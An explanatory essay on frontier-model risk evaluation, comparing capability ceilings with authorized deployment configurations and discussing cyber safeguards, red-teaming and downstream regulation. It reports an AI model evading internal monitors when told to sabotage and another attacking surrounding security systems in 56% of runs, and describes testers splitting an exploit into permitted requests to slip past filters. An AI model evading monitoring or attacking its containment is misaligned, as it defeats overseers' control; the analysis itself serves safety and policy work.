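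The number of changes a year at which the ceiling becomes cheaper than authorization depends on invented labour costs. If a light $1,000 test were enough for each change, authorization would be cheaper up to about 416 changes a year. If experts had to grade every answer, a few changes might be enough to make the ceiling cheaper.

Frequent model upgrades favor authorization, unlike frequent configuration changes. A developer that replaces its model every three months needs four ceiling assessments a year, which together cost $1.08 million. With authorization, it has to reassess only its three configurations each time. The crossover then rises to about 103 changes a year, so authorization suits a company that upgrades its model often but keeps the same scaffold and tools.

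A materiality threshold could also make authorization affordable when changes are frequent. If a cheap test of compute-equivalent gain showed that 450 of the 500 changes were too small to matter, the developer would need to assess only the other 50. Authorization would then cost $553,000 plus the price of those tests, close to the cost of the ceiling.

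## What happens when the tested ceiling is above a danger threshold

Suppose the developer in the hacking example trains a new model, and its evaluators reach 72% under the strongest elicitation. With the same 10-point margin, the ceiling is 82%, well above the danger threshold of 60%. A support tool that uses this model might solve only 25% of the tasks, but the ceiling can't show that. A ceiling below the threshold would clear every configuration it covers, but this one can't clear any of them, including the support tool.

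The developer has more options if only the margin puts the ceiling above the threshold. With a 60% threshold and a 10-point margin, a best score of 54% gives a ceiling of 64%, although no tested configuration has reached the threshold. The developer could bring in more teams, and if they barely raised the best score, that might justify a 5-point margin and a ceiling of 59%. This wouldn't work with a best score of 72%, because the evaluators have already found a dangerous configuration.

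The developer can then withhold the model, or release it with safeguards and limits on use. Releasing it means defending the two claims behind authorization, that every permitted configuration scores below 60% and that the model runs in no others. The elicited score still matters, because an attacker who breaks the safeguards could go from 25% to 72% or more. With the older model, whose ceiling was 56%, breaking the safeguards would have left the attacker below the danger threshold, so the developer could tolerate weaker ones.

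### Why reassuring tests are running out

A developer can also be left without a ceiling because the test is too easy. If a model solves nearly every task, its score is no longer an upper bound on what it might do on harder ones.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours because the model failed so few of the tasks. If a developer had set its danger threshold at a 40-hour working week, the estimate would be below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval would be above it. METR now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

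Hacking tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a similar test that uses flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

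Evaluators can write harder tasks, but this is slow and expensive. Having two experts attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, takes 3,200 hours, or 400 working days. At the $1,000 a day assumed earlier, that costs $400,000, plus the cost of designing the tasks. By the time the test is ready, a newer model may solve most of it.

Developers have started to rely on judgment instead. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives the most weight to its own extensive use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that tests miss, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders can't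 repeat their assessment. Outside testing by METR supported Anthropic's conclusion. Trials that compare people working with and without a model give more direct evidence, though they can take months.

A test can also fail to settle whether a model is above the threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained to comply with every request scored within the range for Anthropic's upper risk tier on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. That reading is fair, but an inconclusive result doesn't establish a ceiling, so a developer that followed the ceiling strategy strictly would have to treat the model as above the threshold until a better test showed otherwise.

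Better tests would make accurate measurement possible again, but the results might not be reassuring. Once a model can do something dangerous, an accurate test will show that it can.

### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI reached that position in cybersecurity with Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

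In tests led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened an HTML file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evaluators had seen the ability directly, so the company didn't need a safety margin to reach this conclusion.

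OpenAI still released the model two days later, arguing that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It started with organisations in its Daybreak Access program and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but blocks exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

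Only a small group of "alpha testers" received the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend advanced defensive work to more users later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

The general release therefore depends on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts worked would be 83%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers that can stop requests the model would have answered, but the refusal rate per request is still a poor measure of how well the safeguards would stop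 a persistent attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more suitable measure, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Developers could report this figure for the complete product, with every safeguard on, and for attackers with different attempt budgets. Evaluators would still have to decide how many attempts a real attacker would make, which is another form of the inference-budget problem.

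Limits on customers also don't stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for a trusted customer. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger and monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools outside the company, with a monitor that can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. In a different test, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

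The card's change log runs to 29 September and lists no change in who may use the advanced cyber capabilities. Its last entry adds "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents have a different scaffold from a chat assistant and potentially a much larger token budget, so a strict authorization scheme would require assessing them separately.

### One set of weights, two Claude models

Anthropic also released a model in two forms on 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks or redirects risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

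Fable checks for harmful hacking requests in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchange, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

Because the filters triggered on every cyber capability test Anthropic ran, the company concluded that Fable was no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. The permitted configuration should therefore score about as high as Opus 4.8, even though the weights can score much higher. This lets Anthropic authorize a strong model using evidence about a weaker one it has already assessed, but the approach works only for requests that trigger the filters.

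Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to try to get past its filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without obtaining a working exploit from Fable alone. Another company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, which tests AI security, used an automated attacker to request harmful or dual-use information in 200 conversations and got useful answers to two dual-use questions. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak but doesn't expect its filters to be perfect.

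These results are good evidence that an amateur working for a weekend would fail, but weaker evidence that a criminal group that could spend months would fail, since 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person. As with Clymer's red team, the testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers.

Astra and Mythos also differ in how far they are above a threshold. Anthropic's cyber policy has two tiers, and Mythos 5.1 is in the lower one, which covers models that give meaningful technical help but still depend on people to complete large operations. Anthropic chose to add stronger safeguards because the model was approaching the upper tier. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic restricted the model after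 it reached the lower thresholds, without concluding that it had crossed the higher ones.

### How these tiers compare with authorized configurations

Both companies now decide which safeguards apply to which users, and they test at least some of the safeguards as deployed. This resembles authorization, but it leaves most other parts of the configuration open, so the permitted range is far wider than in the credit simulation or a medical device plan. A Fable customer can still write any system prompt, connect new tools and build a scaffold with hundreds of agents. Nobody registers a hash of each scaffold or assesses it before use.

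Giving vetted customers access is an even larger departure. OpenAI can't claim that its alpha testers' version is below the danger threshold, because that version includes the abilities that placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI relies instead on who the testers are, what they intend to do and how well they protect their accounts. These are reasonable grounds for giving a power company's security team a tool that could find flaws in the company's systems. But a capability test can't confirm them, and a thief who takes over a tester's account gets the full model.

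Anthropic's Claude Security comes closer to a true authorized configuration. It scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, but all Claude Enterprise customers can use it, even those without direct access to Mythos. Anthropic chooses the scaffold and the task, so evaluators can test the product that customers will use. A user could still submit somebody else's code, but has much less freedom than with an open API.

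The boundaries have also moved between releases. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 carried the stricter safeguards. Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, but its users can now look for flaws in source code, which the old filters often blocked. They still can't use it to write exploits or search for flaws in compiled programs. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding agent can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters. This helps defenders, but the permitted uses changed at the same time as the weights, so evidence about Fable 5 doesn't automatically apply to Fable 5.1.

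### Who can enforce a limit

A developer that hosts a model can refuse requests, cap tokens, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It has the most control over a finished product, less over an API, where customers write their own scaffolds, and none once it publishes the weights.

| Form of access | What the developer controls | What outsiders can change |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Weights, scaffold, tools, token limit and safeguards | What they type or upload |
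| API | Weights, token limit, safeguards and accounts | Prompts, scaffold and tools |
| Outside scaffold that uses several companies' models | Only the calls to its own model | Prompts, scaffold, tools and the choice of other models |
| Published weights | Nothing after release | Everything, including the weights |

Even a developer who in principle has full control over a model's configuration has to verify that the model is running in the declared one. Misconfigured tests in 2026 gave models access that their evaluators had not intended.

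Privacy rules can reduce what a host sees. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers keep their data in their own cloud storage and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. The filters can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but an attacker may split an operation into harmless-looking requests over several weeks, and a developer with no stored history is less likely to connect them.

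Trajectory Labs showed how such a division works. In ten sessions, its testers broke an attack into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixes for a flaw, explanations and small utility programs. They never told Fable the target or the overall goal. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers turned Fable's output into a working exploit using steps supplied by a second, less capable model.

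No filter on Fable alone could have checked the whole attack. Anthropic answers that every success took a lot of manual work, applied only to one task, and probably added little, because it expects the weaker models to achieve comparable results unaided. If they can, these four sessions don't show that Fable made the attacks easier. Giving the same testers the weaker models without Fable and comparing their success rates could settle this.

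Outsiders may also be able to build a strong configuration that a developer keeps for itself. Brown has inferred that outsiders could probably reproduce Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for hard reasoning problems, by putting a scaffold around other models. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that an updated version of the mode scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

Brown's claim is an inference rather than an experimental result, but it has some support. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes a later version of the mode as built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an existing model. A mode built this way could still include special training that outsiders lack. Matching its exam score would also be weaker evidence than matching its performance on a range of tasks. Fable 5.1 has since scored 60.9% on the same exam without tools. Outsiders can therefore now buy access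 to a model that does better on this exam, but the result doesn't show that a scaffold caused the higher score.

If Brown is right, a developer gains little by withholding only its strongest mode while it sells the underlying model through an API, because customers could supply the missing scaffold and pay for the extra tokens. The developer would do better to apply its safeguards to every call and to base its assessment on the strongest scaffold customers could write. It can also look for accounts that send unusual numbers of related requests, though this is harder if an attacker spreads the requests among several companies that don't share data.

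If a model's elicited score is above the danger threshold, limits on use can't make it safe to publish the weights, because the people who download them decide which limits to keep. The same score could be acceptable for a hosted model with strong filters. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss tried to simulate a well-funded attacker before the release because OpenAI couldn't enforce limits on use once the weights were published.

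### Rules for companies that modify a model

A regulator could also place duties on the companies that change a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines this option for the EU and the UK. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's general-purpose model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. The definition covers both a hospital that adapts a model to its records and a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals.

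Regulators could require some developers who modify a model to test it for new dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and report risks and incidents. This gives the duty to the company that knows the change best, but that company often lacks the access to the original model that it needs to test well. For example, a hospital that builds a scaffold has no low-refusal version of the weights, and the original developer has never seen the scaffold, so neither one alone can measure the strongest version of the combined system.

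The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for modifications others make. The developer would then have to add safeguards or restrict what customers may change. This keeps the rules focused on a few large companies, but Williams and colleagues warn that those companies might become too restrictive. A regulator might also have no power to act against a modified model when the original developer's precautions fail.

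Licence terms are one way to impose such restrictions. A developer could forbid customers to remove safeguards, require them to report large changes, or make fine-tuning conditional on a test. If the developer hosts the model, it can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms. Once it has published the weights, it can only sue, which may work against a known company but won't stop an anonymous attacker. Licence terms are therefore better at preventing careless modifications than deliberate misuse.

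Developers could also leave a larger safety buffer for later modifications. In the original hacking example, the ceiling was 56%. If the developer added 8 points for scaffolds and fine-tuning by customers, the ceiling would be 64%, and the model would fail. The larger buffer protects against changes the developer can't see, but it also restricts some models that nobody would have made dangerous. It makes most sense for published weights, which the developer can't recall. It doesn't help with a model that already scores 72%, since no buffer can bring that score below the threshold.

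Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. When governments regulate the original developers, they should include some duties to reduce the risk from later modifications. Regulators should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That seems better than regulating everyone who writes a scaffold, provided that regulators can identify those few developers. A company that hosts the model can help by reporting unusual modifications and heavy use. If the weights are published, regulators would have to rely on what people disclose or on what regulators discover after an attack.
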